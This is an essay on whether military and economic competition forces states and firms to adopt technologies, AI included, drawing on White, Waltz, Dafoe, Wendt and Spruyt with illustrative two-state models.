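# When competition makes a technology compulsory: states, firms and AI

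## Technologies that permit and technologies that compel

In *Medieval Technology and Social Change* (1962), the American medievalist Lynn White Jr. wrote that a new technology "merely opens a door, it does not compel one to enter." He was taking a position in an old dispute about how far a society's tools determine its form of government. Some inventions make a political arrangement possible for the first time, such as a professional army or a nationwide tax register, but that does not mean anyone has to build one. An *enabling technology*, in this sense, makes an outcome possible but does not by itself give anyone a reason to bring it about.

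Even if a technology does not itself force anyone to adopt it, rivals might. A government may dislike a weapon, and dislike even more what it would have to do to its own people to pay for it, but still adopt it because its neighbors have it. *Compulsory adoption* occurs when an actor would rather decline a technology but adopts it because it would otherwise not survive, or would lose its independence or its market. AI now raises the question of whether states and companies that would rather keep power in many hands could do so while their competitors use AI to concentrate it.

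White did not always keep to his own remark. The same book contains his best-known argument, that the stirrup brought about feudalism, the medieval order in which a lord granted land to a vassal in return for military service. *The Great Stirrup Controversy*, by Hemming, summarizes White's account. In the 730s the Frankish ruler Charles Martel saw that a rider braced in stirrups could put far more force behind a lance, so he shifted his army from foot to horse. Because warhorses need pasture, he gave his warriors land. Nobody in White's account seems to have had a choice. In 1970 two historians, D. A. Bullough and Bernard Bachrach, assembled so much contrary evidence from the primary sources that specialists dropped the causal argument, though textbooks still repeat it. Later Peter Connolly reconstructed a Roman saddle, and Ann Hyland, a historian and expert rider, tried it on her own horse.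 Their work showed that a rider can thrust with a heavy lance without stirrups.

The wider debate about whether technology shapes society goes back to Karl Marx, who wrote that the hand-mill "gives you society with the feudal lord" and the steam-mill a society with the industrial capitalist. Smith (1994), in *Does Technology Drive History?*, contrasts this with the view of most historians who have closely studied the origins of technologies, that societies make them and can control them democratically. The two views are less opposed than they look, because a parliament may fully control its own country's arsenals but have no control over a neighbour's.

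White (1974) came nearer to this point in a later address to the American Historical Association, *Technology Assessment from the Stance of a Medieval Historian*. He observed that Muslim rulers adopted gunpowder artillery but avoided the printing press for centuries, although their Maronite, Greek, Armenian and Jewish subjects were running presses. He suspected that the leaders of Islamic society sensed that cheap books would threaten their position, but admitted that, as far as he knew, nobody had yet studied what Muslims said to each other about printing. Whether or not he was right, a ruler without cannon can lose a city to an enemy who has them, while a ruler without printing presses does not face that danger from an enemy who has presses, or at least not soon.

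### Two states and a weapon

Take two neighboring states of equal size, Alder and Birch. In each, an assembly of landowners and towns votes the taxes, which come to 5 percent of what the country produces, and in wartime each calls up a militia. Now a new weapon appears. It is useless to a militia, because the crews have to drill all year. Paying them and the foundries takes another 10 percent of output, which only a permanent tax office can collect. Whoever wants the weapon must therefore accept heavier taxation and a standing army, and neither assembly likes the idea of either. (The figures serve only as illustration.)

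Suppose both states decline the weapon. Their militias are as evenly matched as before, and each state runs, say, a 5 percent risk of conquest in any decade. Although the weapon remains available, both can keep declining it as long as each is fairly sure the other will too.

Then Alder adopts the technology. Its reasons may have nothing to do with Birch. Perhaps its prince wants a province, or troops who do not answer to the assembly. Nobody has compelled Alder, and Birch has made no decision of its own, but Birch's risk of conquest rises to 40 percent a decade while Alder's falls to 1 percent.

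Birch now has to respond. It can adopt the weapon, look for an ally, fortify the passes, pay tribute or accept the risk. Adopting returns its risk to 5 percent but costs 10 percent of output a year, or one full year's output over the decade. On money alone, this is worth doing if Birch values its independence at more than about three years' output, since a cut of 35 points in the risk has to be worth one year (1 ÷ 0.35 ≈ 2.9). Most governments value theirs at much more than that. So the assembly in Birch votes for a standing army even though it still thinks having one is a bad idea, and in this sense adoption is compulsory. Had the weapon raised Birch's risk only from 5 to 8 percent, the threshold would have been about 33 years' output, and Birch might reasonably have declined. The degree of compulsion therefore depends on how much the adopter gains over the decliner, what adoption costs,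 and what other defenses the decliner has.

At the end both states pay three times the old tax, both keep a standing army, and each runs the same risk as at the start. Both assemblies would be better off if neither state had adopted the weapon. Whether they could have avoided this depends on what each side wants. If each would rather dominate its neighbor than live beside it in peace, each will adopt the weapon regardless of what the other does. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and a mere promise to abstain will not hold in it. If both would rather leave the weapon alone, and each fears only that the other will not, the problem is a lack of trust, and inspections or a treaty might be enough to solve it. *Coordinated restraint* is an agreement or shared norm by which rivals all forgo or limit a technology that none would forgo alone.

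In 1139, at the Second Lateran Council, Pope Innocent II banned the crossbow on moral grounds, except against infidels. White considers the ban unenforceable because no other portable weapon of the time matched the crossbow's range and force, and because in the heat of war soldiers could see any enemy as an infidel. His account is good evidence that soldiers kept using the crossbow, but weaker evidence that competition compelled its use. Stronger evidence would be a case of a prince who wanted to give up the weapon but did not dare.

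### Elimination, copying and anticipation

A weapon can spread to every army in a region in three different ways, and a historian would need different evidence for each.

Birch may refuse to change and lose the war. Alder then absorbs it, and every surviving state has the weapon, although no government has changed its mind. This is *selection*, a change in a population because some members disappear or shrink while others survive and grow. To show it, a historian needs a list of states that includes those that disappeared, and has to establish that states that refused a technology disappeared more often than those that adopted it, and that refusing it was the cause. Establishing the cause is hard. The Anglo-Saxons knew of stirrups, fought at Hastings without them, and lost their kingdom to the Normans, but stirrups may not explain the defeat. Hemming, summarizing the military historian Philippe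 Contamine, notes that Norman riders of the period seem often to have thrown their lances or stabbed overhand, which would have made little use of the advantage that White credited to the stirrup. A single conquest also can't show that states that refused a technology disappeared more often than those that adopted it.

Birch may instead lose a province, survive, and copy the army that beat it. Copying the practices of successful rivals is usually called *emulation*. If that is what happened, the reform should come after the defeat and resemble the victor's army more than other models, and states that have not lost a war should be slower to change. Even when the evidence fits, rulers may have had other motives. By the end of the fourteenth century, European armies had practically discarded the trebuchet, a stone-thrower worked by a counterweight, in favor of cannon. The cannon of the time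 were expensive and slow to load, and they could rarely hit the same spot on a wall twice. White thinks they probably won out because of their roar and flash, and because owning something so extravagant was a mark of status. If he is right, rulers across Europe adopted a weapon that gave them no advantage in a siege, and a scholar who counted only adoptions would wrongly conclude that military necessity drove the change.

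States may also adapt without a war. Birch's assembly hears that Alder is building foundries and votes the money at once. This is *anticipatory adaptation*: a government changes before any defeat because it foresees one. It leaves no conquered states or lost battles to count. If every state arms during a peaceful century, the cause could be overwhelming competitive pressure or simply that rulers like armies. Distinguishing these explanations requires evidence about expectations: what ministers wrote to one another, what the assembly heard before it voted, and whether states with no dangerous neighbor did without the weapon.

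Sincere fear can also be mistaken. Walton (2019), in *Technological determinism(s) and the study of war*, remarks that soldiers and political leaders often see technology as transformative, and that military historians can also fall into tacitly deterministic explanations. A government that overrates a weapon may adopt it in response to a partly imaginary threat, and a historian who shares that mistake will then report that the government had no choice.

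Much of the argument over compulsion depends on whether people think competition works by eliminating states that fail to adapt or by leading states to adapt in anticipation of the threat. A low rate of conquest is evidence against elimination but not against anticipation, since states that adapt in time survive. But anyone who defends anticipation on those grounds has to explain what would count as evidence against it. If every adoption is treated as foresight and every refusal as a sign that the threat was not yet serious, no historical case could disprove the claim.

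### Adoption, centralization and autocracy

Birch got the weapon, the tax office and the standing army together because the example assumes they are inseparable. Real technologies are seldom tied so closely to their political effects, but people who write about them often treat three claims as one: that states adopt the technology, that adopting it centralizes power, and that centralized power ends in autocracy. A state can adopt a technology without centralizing power, or centralize power without becoming an autocracy.

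*Centralization* means the movement of decisions, revenue and force from many hands to few, whether in a state or in a firm. A technology can spread without it. In White's stirrup argument, which has its faults, the new cavalry leads the ruler to disperse power by giving his vassals land, and with it the means of making war. The military historian Stephen Morillo reverses the cause and effect. He argues that early medieval rulers relied on horsemen because their governments were too weak to recruit and train good infantry, whereas a horse-owning nobility trained its own sons.

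The second claim depends on the *centralization advantage*, the competitive gain from using a technology under centralized rather than dispersed control. Suppose that Birch's towns could keep the weapon in their own arsenals at the same expense, but that their crews were slightly worse than those of a single standing army, so that the risk of conquest was 8 percent a decade instead of 5. Alder's example would still force Birch to adopt the weapon, since the risk without it is 40 percent. A centrally controlled weapon would lower that risk by 35 points, but only 3 of those points would come from centralization, and an assembly that cared about its powers might well accept 3 points of added risk to keep them. An observer who credited all 35 points to centralization would overstate its advantage by more than a factor of ten.

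People who infer autocracy from centralization often confuse autocracy with *state capacity*, which is a state's ability to tax, administer and enforce its decisions. For two centuries, the English crown had the authority to order villagers to practice archery but lacked the means to make them do it. In 1365 Edward III commanded all sheriffs to suppress football, handball, bowling, cockfighting and other games so that men would spend their Sundays and holidays shooting the longbow. The crown added tennis and dice to the list in 1388 and still issued such measures in the sixteenth century, but archery kept declining. In 1595 Elizabeth's army gave up the longbow for the musket, which White considers technically inferior but which less well-trained men could use.

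A state can acquire those means and still share power. Birch's new tax office might triple revenue while the assembly still votes on the budget each year and dismisses generals it does not trust. One of those generals could also overthrow the assembly, since a standing army is better suited to a coup than a militia that goes home for the harvest. But the coup would have other causes too, and the weapon and the tax would not be enough to explain it. Confident predictions about such chains are hard to justify, because someone who gives each of the three claims a 70% chance, granted the one before it, should give all three together a chance of about one in three.

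Some scholars, including the international relations theorist Kenneth Waltz and the political scientist Allan Dafoe, expect competition to push states, and in Dafoe's view whole economies, toward whatever succeeds. Others answer that competitors can refuse a technology, because many states and firms survive for a long time without copying the leader. Some scholars think competition favors dispersed power, so actors that spread decision-making widely do best. Others believe rivals can agree to hold back, even from a technology that none of them would give up alone.

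## The case that competition forces adoption

The argument that rivals can force a state to adopt a technology usually starts from Kenneth Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979), although the book says little about particular technologies. Waltz begins from anarchy, meaning that no authority stands above states, so a state under attack has to protect itself. He also assumes that states want to survive, since a state that no longer exists can't pursue any other aim. From these premises he built *structural realism*, the theory that anarchy pushes states toward similar security behavior, whatever their internal aims.

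*Notes on Waltz*, a set of lecture notes, likens this method to that of Thomas Hobbes, who in *Leviathan* drew a large conclusion about political society from a few modest premises about human nature. Because Waltz assumes so little, his argument is hard to reject. Even two states that only want to be left alone can end up like Alder and Birch, because neither can be sure what the other wants, or will want in twenty years. In *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000), Waltz quotes Immanuel Kant's similar view that a powerful neighbor can injure a weaker country merely by being powerful.

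### States as firms

Waltz took his model from the economics of markets. A market arises without a designer, because many firms each try to make a living, and once it exists it limits what any of them can do. A baker may dislike a new kind of oven, but if rivals who use it sell bread at half her price, she has to buy one, find customers who will pay more, or close. An economist can predict roughly what bread will cost without knowing anything about her character. Waltz thought a theorist could likewise explain why states come to resemble each other without studying each ruler's mind.

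Waltz describes two mechanisms. The first is selection, in which states that do badly shrink or disappear. In the second, which he calls socialization, states survive but give up unusual behavior because deviating from successful practice puts them at too great a disadvantage. Emulation is the part of socialization that matters most for weapons. Waltz does not always separate the two, and he combines them in a much-quoted sentence when he writes that if some states do well, others "will emulate them or fall by the wayside."

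One of his examples of emulation is the Prussian general staff, a permanent body of trained officers who planned campaigns in peacetime. After Prussia beat Austria in 1866 and France in 1870, the major continental powers and Japan soon imitated its staff system. Britain and the United States did not, which Waltz attributes to their being outside the immediate arena of competition. This is roughly the pattern we would expect from emulation, since states copied the victor's model after its victories and sheltered states did not. Waltz's explanation for Britain and the United States is not circular, because we can tell that they were sheltered from the fact that sea separated them from the Prussian army, without relying on their failure to copy it.

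Waltz also cites the Bolsheviks, who took power in Russia in 1917 preaching world revolution and scorning ordinary diplomacy. By 1922 they were signing a treaty with capitalist Germany. They had already changed their army in 1918, when Leon Trotsky stopped soldiers from electing their officers and began recruiting men who had served the tsar. The Bolsheviks plainly would have preferred not to make these army changes, so the changes are better evidence of compulsion than the adoption of a weapon that rulers wanted anyway. But much of the danger came from a civil war, so rivalry between states only partly explains them.

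States disappear much less often than firms do, a weakness in the analogy that Waltz himself saw. If few states disappear, elimination can't explain much of the resemblance among those that remain, so copying has to explain most of it.

A state also doesn't always have to adopt a stronger rival's weapon. Mearsheimer (2009), in *Reckless States and Realism*, explains that Waltz's states can respond to a threat by building up their own capabilities, which Waltz calls internal balancing, or by joining a coalition, which he calls external balancing. Alliances can therefore relieve the pressure to adopt. Waltz even expects coalitions to form against any state that accumulates too much power, so if Alder's new weapon made it dominant, all its neighbors might unite against it. In his theory, competition compels a threatened state to respond, but it compels the adoption of a given technology only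 when allies are scarce, unreliable or too weak.

### Whether states have to be rational

In Waltz's theory, competition spreads practices that work, whatever rulers' reasons for adopting them and whether or not anyone understands the process. "The theory requires no assumptions of rationality," he wrote. One ruler may create a general staff out of vanity and another may refuse one after careful thought, but if the vain ruler's army wins, general staffs will spread.

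Mearsheimer, another leading realist, objects to this. He defines a rational state as one that pays attention to its surroundings, estimates how others will respond, compares the drawbacks and prospects of different strategies, and looks beyond the immediate consequences. Such a state can still guess wrong, because rivals conceal their strength and nobody knows beforehand how an army will fight. But Waltz also allows for a worse failing, in which states ignore relevant information, often because an interest group or a determined individual has captured policy. Napoleonic France, Imperial Germany, Imperial Japan and Nazi Germany all tried to dominate their regions, although in Waltz's theory other powers will band together to defeat any such attempt.

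Mearsheimer thinks this much folly damages Waltz's theory in three ways. The theory can't explain what states do, which Waltz concedes, leaving that to a separate theory of foreign policy. Waltz claims that it can still explain international outcomes, such as the recurrence of balances of power, but Mearsheimer replies that outcomes depend mostly on what the great powers do, so a theory that can't predict their behavior is unlikely to predict the results. He also argues that a world full of reckless great powers would be more competitive than the one Waltz describes. An essay on the website E-IR argues that the two men are talking past each other because they mean different things by rationality.

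Changing the definition does not settle the matter for technology, because the mechanisms require different amounts of good judgment. Elimination requires none. Copying requires leaders to see who won and imitate the winner, though they may not know why it won. Anticipatory adaptation requires far more judgment, since a government has to predict correctly how a war that has not happened would go. States seldom die, so the case for compulsion rests mainly on copying and anticipation, and therefore on some of the rationality that Waltz hoped to do without. Mearsheimer's last objection also partly supports compulsion, because if Alder may attack even when attacking is foolish, Birch has more reason to arm.

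Waltz's 2000 article gives a good example of anticipation failing. The British prime minister Stanley Baldwin said that if he had called for rearmament against Germany in 1935, his party would have lost the next election. The government saw the danger, but the voters stood in the way. Barry Posen, whose work Mearsheimer summarizes, argues that states follow realist logic when other states seriously threaten them, and that the bad habits of their military organizations take over in quieter times. This might account for such cases. If he is right, the pressure to adopt rises and falls with the danger, and is not constant in a world without a government.

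### Rivalry and Marx's theory of history

Waltz wrote mostly about how states treat each other, but he noticed that outside pressure also changes them internally. He observed that liberal democracies begin to look less liberal when they prepare for a war they fear, and that German historians had doubted whether peaceful states could develop under daily threat. Bertram (1990), in *International Competition in Historical Materialism*, went further and used rivalry between states to fill a gap in Karl Marx's claim that productive technology shapes society.

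Chibber (2011), in *What Is Living and What Is Dead*, explains the claim as the philosopher G. A. Cohen defended it in 1978. Every society has *productive forces* (roughly, its tools, skills and technical knowledge) and *relations of production* (the property rights that determine who controls land, workshops and labor). Cohen's theory predicts that when one set of relations falls into crisis, the set best suited to developing the productive forces further will replace it. On this view, history would take much the same course if it started again from the same point.

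Cohen's theory explains which class wins a struggle by the good effects its victory will have on production, but a future effect can't help anyone win a fight today. Lords and peasants fight over rent and land, not for the future growth of output. Chibber agrees with the historian Robert Brenner that before capitalism such transitions were unintended consequences of people defending the property they already had, and that who won depended on the struggle itself.

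Bertram answers that these societies have neighbors. Suppose Birch's lords hold their peasants by force and take most of what they grow, while Alder's farmers own their land and have a reason to improve it. Over a few generations Alder has more grain, more iron and more to tax, and so a stronger army. Birch may then lose a war and have Alder's property law imposed on it, or its rulers may foresee defeat and free the peasants themselves. In both cases the more productive arrangement spreads, although nobody in Birch fought to raise productivity. Rivalry between states thus explains why more productive arrangements spread, as Cohen's theory requires, through Waltz's mechanisms of selection and adaptation.

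Rivalry by itself supports less determinism than the strong version of the Marxist theory claims. In that version, as Chibber describes it, the new relations must be the best available for production. In weaker versions, they only have to let production keep developing, or even just preserve what it has achieved. Birch has to keep up with Alder, not with the most productive society imaginable, and if all the states in a region are equally backward, none of them has to change. Rivalry can also spread a less productive arrangement, as when a rich trading city with no army falls to a poor neighbor with a good one. Once war decides which societies survive, the theory has to cover what wins wars as well as what raises output.

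### Dafoe's conditions

Allan Dafoe proposed a theory of that kind in a 2015 article, *On Technological Determinism*, in *Science, Technology, & Human Values*. Scholars mostly use "technological determinism" as a criticism. Dafoe wanted a defensible version, so he had to explain why people would let a technology shape what they do when they are free to do otherwise. His answer, which he calls *military-economic adaptationism*, is that intense military or economic competition steers technology and society toward whatever wins that competition.

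The things that compete, in this theory, are technologies together with the people, rules and organizations that operate them. Birch's new weapon, its tax office and its standing army make up one such configuration, and the same weapon in the hands of town militias would make up another. Dafoe's thesis applies under three conditions:

1. Competition is intense and lasts a long time.
2. Technology makes new configurations possible.
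3. Some of these configurations give a military or economic advantage.

How far elimination alone spreads a technology depends partly on how long the competition lasts. In a hypothetical group of a hundred states, fifty have a new weapon, fifty do not, and no state copies another. If the states without the weapon run a 40 percent risk of conquest each decade and the others a 1 percent risk, adopters make up about 82 percent of the survivors after thirty years. If the risks are 8 percent and 5 percent, adopters make up only 52 percent by then, and their share takes three centuries to reach 72 percent. Few rivalries stay intense that long, so elimination alone will rarely make a technology universal when its advantage is small.

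Dafoe draws three implications. Advantageous configurations should spread faster than others, which he calls differential proliferation. The configurations in use should show adaptation, meaning that their parts suit competition as if designed for it. Societies should also move in a common direction over the long run as the advantages accumulate. Some of these implications are better tests than others. To show adaptation, a historian has to establish that a feature helps its users win. That can't be assumed, because early cannon spread across Europe while they were still poor at breaking walls. Long-run trends are weaker evidence still, because population growth or the accumulation of knowledge could produce many of the same trends without rivalry.

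None of this requires many states to die, because governments can also reject bad arrangements by testing them. Dafoe takes this idea from Walter Vincenti, an aeronautical engineer who wrote about the history of his field. Engineers can test a model wing in a wind tunnel and reject a bad design without building and crashing an aircraft. Dafoe calls the political equivalent vicarious selection. War games, staff studies and reports from other countries' wars let a government discard an arrangement before an enemy destroys it. This is the anticipatory adaptation that Alder's foundries provoked in Birch, and it can work much faster than conquest. But it depends on how well the test matches real conditions. The same physics applies in a wind tunnel as in flight, whereas officers write the rules of a war game and may share the same mistaken idea of the next war.

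### Electricity in Britain

Dafoe's most useful case concerns electricity supply in Britain, which the historian Thomas Hughes had described in *Networks of Power* (1983). Before the First World War the British kept their power stations small and local, and Greater London alone had 65 electrical utilities. Bigger stations linked into a network would have produced cheaper power. The British knew such a system could work, because engineers around Newcastle were already running a large regional one. Parliament and the municipalities accepted the inefficiency because they wanted to preserve the authority of local government.

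Then the war came, and munitions factories needed far more power than the local stations could supply. The British began to link up their systems, at the expense of the local control they had protected for decades. They had kept that control while its disadvantages were bearable, and gave way when keeping it risked defeat, without first having suffered one. Few cases come so close to compulsory adoption, because the record of Britain's reluctance predates the pressure.

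In 1919, with the war won, Parliament took the compulsory powers out of a bill meant to consolidate the electricity industry. It created a Central Electricity Board to build a national grid only in 1926, in peacetime, when the argument was mainly about cheap power for industry. The war had broken the old arrangement, but local interests recovered some of their strength when the danger passed, before a new arrangement was complete. This fits Dafoe's insistence that competition has to be prolonged as well as intense. Centralization was also limited, because although control over electricity moved from town halls toward national bodies, Parliament went on legislating for them as before.

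The case also shows how Dafoe hopes to reconcile determinists with the historians who reject determinism. He thinks both can be right because they work at different scales. A historian who follows a single town council through its meetings will find people with real choices, arguing about what they value, while someone who compares industrial countries over half a century will find that they all built grids. Dafoe treats his thesis as a special case of a broader theory, sociotechnical selectionism, in which many other pressures, such as the interests of particular social groups, also help determine which technologies survive. Military and economic competition determines the outcome only when it outweighs those other pressures.

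### Small advantages and large differences

Competition can outweigh strong preferences against a technology even when the technology is only slightly better. A nurse is still useful to a hospital if her colleague is 10 percent better, but an army that is 10 percent worse than its enemy may be no use at all, because the outcome of a battle depends on relative performance.

Economists who study conflict often write the chance that side A defeats side B as *aᵐ / (aᵐ + bᵐ)*, where *a* and *b* measure the strength of the two sides and *m* measures how decisive the contest is. If A is 10 percent stronger and *m* is 1, A wins about 52 percent of the time. With the same advantage, A wins 72 percent of the time if *m* is 10 and about 95 percent if *m* is 30. If both sides become ten times stronger, their chances don't change, so progress they share doesn't relieve the competitive pressure.

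Advantages can also build on each other. A state that wins a province gains its taxes and recruits, and enters the next war with a larger lead. The loser may never get another chance to show that its ways were better in other respects. A people can therefore be right to prefer town militias, local power stations or an untaxed peasantry, and still be unable to keep them.

The same reasoning suggests that a small advantage will not compel adoption when a contest is indecisive. Mountains, fortresses, allies or plain luck can make *m* low, which leaves the weaker side free to follow its preferences. Predicting adoption therefore requires knowing how much the contest rewards being slightly ahead, as well as the size of the technical advantage.

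### Where rivalry leaves the least choice

Dafoe expects competition to constrain people most when groups fight each other and have no institutions in common. A defeated group can then lose everything, and no court or parliament can ban a harmful but effective method for all sides at once. A group that gives up the method alone bears all of the resulting disadvantage.

He places competition in regulated markets at the other extreme. Firms compete hard, but a government can ban child labor or cap the working day for all of them, so no firm loses business to a less scrupulous rival by complying. When a firm fails, its owners and workers are still alive and free to try something else. Competition can still force a firm to adopt a technology where the rules are weak or stop at a border, but a common authority gives the people who live with the technology some way to refuse it together.

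This ranking shows where Dafoe and Waltz differ. Waltz distinguishes changes *of* the international system from changes *in* it. He puts new weapons in the second group because they alter how states protect themselves but leave them without a government above them. He considers nuclear weapons the greatest such change in modern history, but thinks the source of the pressure remains and a state still can't be sure that today's friend will not be tomorrow's enemy. For Dafoe, the pressure depends on how hard the rivals are actually competing as well as on the lack of a common authority.

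Dafoe accepts that military competition is much weaker today than it was for most of history. This seriously limits his thesis, because he expects war to constrain choice more than any other form of competition. Waltz gives some support for this limit, though he doesn't draw that conclusion himself. He wrote that war might have been "good business" before 1789 but had seldom paid since. If conquest seldom pays, fewer states will attempt it, and a state that declines a technology has less to fear from its neighbors than the princes of early modern Europe did. Dafoe's thesis should then describe those princes better than it describes most governments now, unless economic competition has become strong enough to replace war or war becomes profitable again.

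## The case that competition leaves room to decline

If military competition has weakened as much as Dafoe accepts, many states might now decline a technology and survive. Alexander Wendt had already argued in *Social Theory of International Politics* (1999) that elimination explains little about modern states. Wendt, a constructivist, thinks shared ideas shape what states want more than weapons and wealth do. He writes about whether states come to see each other as enemies, rivals or friends, not which weapons they buy, but his argument about elimination applies to any trait that states can gain or lose.

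### When survival is easy

Elimination can spread a trait only if states without it often die. Wendt takes this point from Timothy McKeown, who observed that when survival is hard, unfit states are soon replaced after the environment changes, but when survival is easy, inefficient states carry on. Wendt grants that survival was once hard. He cites Robert Carneiro's estimate that the world had 600,000 independent political units in 1000 BC, compared with about 200 today, and he thinks many of them disappeared partly because they were bad at power politics. Before institutions existed to restrain them, a few aggressive states could force the rest to behave the same way.

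Spread over 3,000 years, that fall is a net loss of about 2.6 percent a decade, so the number of units halved roughly every 260 years. A process that slow can transform a continent, but a ruler deciding whether to pay for cannon would hardly notice it in a lifetime. Carneiro's figure also does not show how many units were conquered and how many merged peacefully, or whether the conquered ones had refused anything their conquerors used.

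Wendt thinks that states have survived much more easily since the Peace of Westphalia, the 1648 settlement often used to date the modern state system. Wars continued, but they destroyed fewer states. Germany and Japan fought wars that seemed suicidal and became great powers again. When Iraq seized Kuwait in 1990, an international coalition drove it out, although most of the coalition's members had no selfish stake in Kuwait. A realist can answer that states are harder to kill than people. Wendt replies that this doesn't explain why weak states survive among strong ones, or why states die less often than they used to. He attributes the change to sovereignty, by which states recognize each other's rights to life, liberty and property and limit their own aggression. States that compete poorly can therefore still survive, and Wendt calls this leeway "slack".

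Kuwait supports Wendt's argument less than it seems to. It survived despite being weak because other countries had kept up with military technology and were willing to use it on Kuwait's behalf. One state may be able to decline a technology because its protectors have adopted it. A state can also survive and still lose a great deal. In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad argue that countries adopt new technology to avoid becoming vulnerable to attack or coercion. They also argue that the structure of the international system affects how hard states compete, and therefore how willing leaders are to speed up adoption.

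If fear of rivals drives adoption, countries with similar incomes and domestic politics should adopt technologies faster in decades when competition between states is harsh and slower when it relaxes. If the pace is the same in both, the slack that Wendt describes gives governments real freedom to decline. A difference in pace would not prove compulsion, because rivalry might only lead governments to adopt sooner what they wanted anyway, such as railways. Testing for compulsion requires a sample that includes technologies governments were trying to avoid.

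### Leagues, cities and kingdoms

Severe competition can also leave more than one arrangement in place. Hendrik Spruyt's *Institutional Selection in International Relations* (1994) describes three that were competing in Europe by the early fourteenth century. In the territorial states, chiefly England and France, a king claimed final authority over everyone inside fixed borders. The city-states, which grew out of two or three hundred self-governing communes in Italy, had borders but often no clear chain of authority within them. The city-leagues had neither borders nor a clear chain of authority. The largest, the Hanseatic League, joined between 160 and 200 towns and monopolized most of northern Europe's trade.

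Territorial states, city leagues and city-states could all raise more resources than feudal lords could, and the cities did very well at first. The leagues and city-states did not clearly lose until about the middle of the seventeenth century, so for some three hundred years a merchant town could prosper without belonging to a territorial state. In *The Sovereign State and Its Competitors*, Spruyt argues that the victory of territorial states was not inevitable, and he rejects the familiar explanation that they won because they were bigger and better at war.

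His own explanation starts with trade. Kings wanted to get rid of the local coins, measures and courts that made commerce expensive, because richer towns paid more tax. In France the number of mints fell from roughly three hundred to thirty by the early fourteenth century. The Hanseatic towns mistrusted each other too much to agree on a currency or a set of weights. They relied on family ties to keep merchants honest, forbade marriage to outsiders, and could cut off two fingers of a merchant who went into business with an outsider.

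The league was also a poor treaty partner, because a king who signed with the Hansa could not be sure which towns he had bound. When it made peace with England in 1437, its Prussian towns refused to sign, but the league insisted that they were still owed the English concessions. In the sixteenth century, English negotiators asked for a list of member towns to learn which ships could claim the league's privileges, but the league refused. When England complained of piracy by members, the league answered that it had no control over individual towns.

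At Westphalia the princes refused to recognize the Hanseatic League, but they let Bremen, Hamburg and Lübeck take part as city-states. Spruyt infers from this that they were judging the league's kind of organization, not its strength. Other governments went on treating Bremen, Hamburg and many other small places as independent for centuries. Meanwhile, people inside the losing forms of organization defected to territorial states or copied them.

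In Spruyt's account, competition still constrained polities, since the Hansa did disappear, but it required only a border and someone who could make promises for everyone inside it. Hamburg met that standard without a king or a large army. If Spruyt is right, an observer who saw only that kingdoms had won would overstate what competition required and miss how much a small republic could refuse.

Someone who believes competition compels adoption can answer that the rulers who decided whom to recognize also had the armies. Some of what Spruyt writes supports this answer. He says that a more orderly economy went together with a greater capacity to wage war, that territorial rulers gradually encroached on the Hanseatic towns, and that the league would have been difficult to exclude in its prime. His article therefore supports the claim that war was only part of the explanation better than it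 supports the stronger claim that the ability to wage war did not matter.

The order of events could help separate the two explanations. If kings turned away from the league and towns deserted it while it was still winning its wars, its inability to keep a promise was weakening it. If towns deserted only after princes had begun taking the league's towns by force, recognition looks more like a formality that followed conquest. The quarrels with England favor Spruyt's explanation because they came well before 1648. The refusal at Westphalia is weaker evidence, since the league had already declined by then.

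### Copying for standing

Waltz's and Dafoe's arguments both depend on states copying what works, at least for the most part. But governments may instead copy what they admire. Wendt distinguishes material success, which means gaining power or wealth, from success in status, and adds that the standards for both vary by time and place. Medieval Europeans often thought living a God-fearing life was more important than making money. Conquest once brought rulers glory, but now it makes their states pariahs. A practice can therefore spread to every state because people come to expect it of a proper state, even if it doesn't help any of them win wars.

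The sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell used the term *institutional isomorphism* for the tendency of organizations in the same field to grow alike whether or not this makes them more efficient. Dana Eyre and Mark Suchman applied the idea to conventional weapons, arguing that governments buy them partly because people expect a modern state to own them. Wendt's own evidence comes from John Meyer and his colleagues, who found that states rapidly became more alike in form in the late twentieth century, although no state's survival depended on it. This is awkward for the view that danger makes states alike, because by Wendt's account survival was easy in that period. But the finding concerns the organization of states in general, and governments may be more careful when copying armies than when copying ministries.

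Prestige and effectiveness are hard to distinguish. Wendt notes that material success can itself be a source of status. After a war, nobody knows for certain which part of the winner's army won it, so a government that copies the most admired army in full may be following a sensible rule of thumb. A weapon can also protect its owner without working well. If Alder's generals believe that Birch's new guns are deadly, they won't attack, and Birch's assembly will have gained some security from guns that seem to be only for show.

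If a third state, Cedar, is on an island that no enemy can reach, and it still buys the guns as soon as Birch does and in the same numbers, then danger can't be Cedar's reason. What a government does after the purchase is also evidence of its motive. One that expects an invasion pays for powder, spare parts and year-round drill, while one that wants to look modern can stop once it has paraded the guns. By Cedar's test, the Prussian general staff is evidence of compulsion, since Britain and the United States, which were sheltered, did not rush to copy it. Early cannon are evidence of prestige buying, if White was right about their roar and flash.

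### Explaining whatever happened

Dafoe warned that a theory like his invites "just so stories," a reference to Rudyard Kipling's tales of how the leopard got its spots and the like. Anyone who knows which arrangement survived can invent an advantage that it must have had, and anyone who knows which one did not spread can invent an obstacle. Haym and Motin (2025), in *Best Practices and Elite Belief*, ask why Meiji Japan succeeded in modernizing its state while Qing China failed. A proponent of the theory can say that Japan responded to competitive pressure and that something in China blocked it. Both statements may be true, but if the obstacle is added to the theory only after China has failed, the theory has not predicted anything.

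Spruyt found the same problem in the economics of institutions, whose tools he was borrowing. Scholars in the field tend to assume that an institution exists because people wanted what it does. They also decide after the event whether transaction costs, the costs of making and enforcing a bargain, were high or low. He proposes to set out the choices people had at the time, look at what they chose, and name the signs of success beforehand. For the late Middle Ages, he names a common coinage, standard weights and measures, centralized courts, and the ability to keep an international agreement. This is an improvement, although Spruyt, writing in 1994, picked those signs knowing that the territorial state had won.

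Dafoe's theory can be tested if historians measure the intensity of a rivalry without looking at who adopted what. They can estimate it from wars, threats and lost territory. If useless arrangements spread just as fast as useful ones among states in mortal danger, the theory is wrong.

These remedies concern how to explain a case, but Matthijs Maas, in *No True Scotland* (2026), worries about which cases people accept as evidence in the first place. He collects examples of societies that took surprising technological paths. Cahokia, in North America, became a complex and dominant hierarchical society without writing, and sailors in the Marshall Islands navigated with charts made of sticks. Maas finds that determinists often dismiss such examples on the ground that these were not true technological civilizations. But if a civilization is defined as a society with writing, roads and a standing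 army, then finding that all civilizations developed these things only restates the definition. Maas calls theories protected in this way "functionally unfalsifiable."

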